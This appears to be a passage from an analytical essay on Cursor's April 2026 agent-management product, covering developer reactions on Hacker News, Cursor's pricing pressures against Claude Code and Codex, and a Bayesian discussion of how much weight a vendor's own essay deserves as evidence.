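On April 2, 2026, Cursor released a product built around managing agents. The WIRED article *Cursor Launches a New AI Agent Experience to Take On Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026) describes a window that looks more like a chatbot than a code editor. The developer types a task into a central box and follows all her agents, local and cloud, in a sidebar list. She can start a feature in the cloud, then bring the session to her own machine to edit and test the code.

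Cursor wrote the Cursor 3 interface from scratch but kept the old editor in a separate window. InfoQ (2026) observes that Claude Code runs in the terminal and Copilot sits inside an editor, while Cursor 3 makes the editor a fallback. Nelle told Zeff that much of the product behind Cursor's early success was "not as important going forward anymore". He and Robbins said they didn't mind which window people used, as long as they used Cursor.

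Some customers objected to handing more of the work to agents. In a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage, seamossfet wanted the developer to drive and the agent to assist, writing, "I still want to _code_ not just vibe my way through tickets." For seamossfet, seeing small excerpts in a chat window made it harder to keep the whole program in mind. Another user, who writes low-level Linux code, chose Cursor mainly for Tab because he wanted small, fast programs that he understood.

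Cursor's Lee Robinson, posting as leerob, replied that the company "very much still" believed in letting the developer drive. He wrote that people could view and edit files in the new window and that the old interface would keep improving. That partly satisfied seamossfet, who admitted reacting too quickly. Another customer had nearly canceled after reading the announcement, then tried the product and found that the editor was still there.

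However, Every quotes Robinson as saying at a Cursor-sponsored event that "the IDE" (an editor with built-in programming tools) "is kind of dead". The two statements are compatible if he meant that developers no longer spend most of their day in the editor but still need it for some tasks. Even then, a customer would be unsure which kind of work Cursor plans to improve most.

The thread was about an hour old when frontpage copied it and, like the forum complaints about cloud agents, it can't show how many customers felt this way. One engineer in the thread reported the opposite experience, saying that many colleagues working on a large shared codebase now started with agents and made smaller edits by hand, which hadn't been true six months earlier.

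### What Cursor had to gain

Cursor needed a new product because Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold it the models it ran on, now competed with it through their own coding agents. By the time of Truell's essay, Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, more than twice the $1 billion that daily.dev gives as a minimum for Cursor.

Price made the competition harder. Zeff reports that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code or Codex could buy well over $1,000 of use. If Cursor had bought that much use at list price and charged the same $200, it would have lost at least $800 a month on each customer who used the full allowance. Cursor had ended its heavily subsidized plan in June 2025, and several developers told Zeff they had since moved most of their work elsewhere. Cursor responded partly by training cheaper models. One Hacker News commenter said his $20 Cursor plan lasted far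 longer with Composer 2 than a $20 Claude plan did.

Commenters disagreed about whether Cursor was promoting agents to sell more tokens. One wrote that agents are "where they can charge you more". Others replied that a company with fixed subscriptions earns more when customers use less. Both can be right, because Cursor's plans include a usage allowance and charge for use beyond it. The company saves money when customers stay within the allowance and can earn more when they exceed it.

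Truell's division into eras also suited Cursor. It made the synchronous agent, which rivals were using to win customers, look like a short stage, and it ended with the kind of agent that Cursor had relaunched two days earlier. In December 2025 he had pitched the company differently, saying that Cursor let experts work on the details of their code and also hand over whole tasks when they wanted to (Fortune, 2025). His emphasis may have changed because competition grew or because models improved, and both happened during those months.

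A motive like this makes the essay weaker evidence for the thesis, but it isn't evidence against it. Suppose a reader initially gives the thesis a 50% chance of being true, and Cursor would publish the essay with 90% probability if the thesis were true and 60% if it were false. The essay should then raise the reader's estimate to only 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If an independent researcher would publish the same conclusion with 60% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, the estimate should rise from 50% to about 86% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)). If Cursor would have published the essay whether or not the thesis was true, the estimate should stay at 50%.

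Agreement among companies that sell agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share the same motive. Their customers' behavior and outside counts of pull requests are better evidence. The critics in the Hacker News thread have motives too, since many of them enjoy writing code and earn their living from it, but having a motive doesn't refute either side. One critic argued that nobody can really monitor a program by casually reading diffs. A company could test this by planting known bugs in agents' pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.
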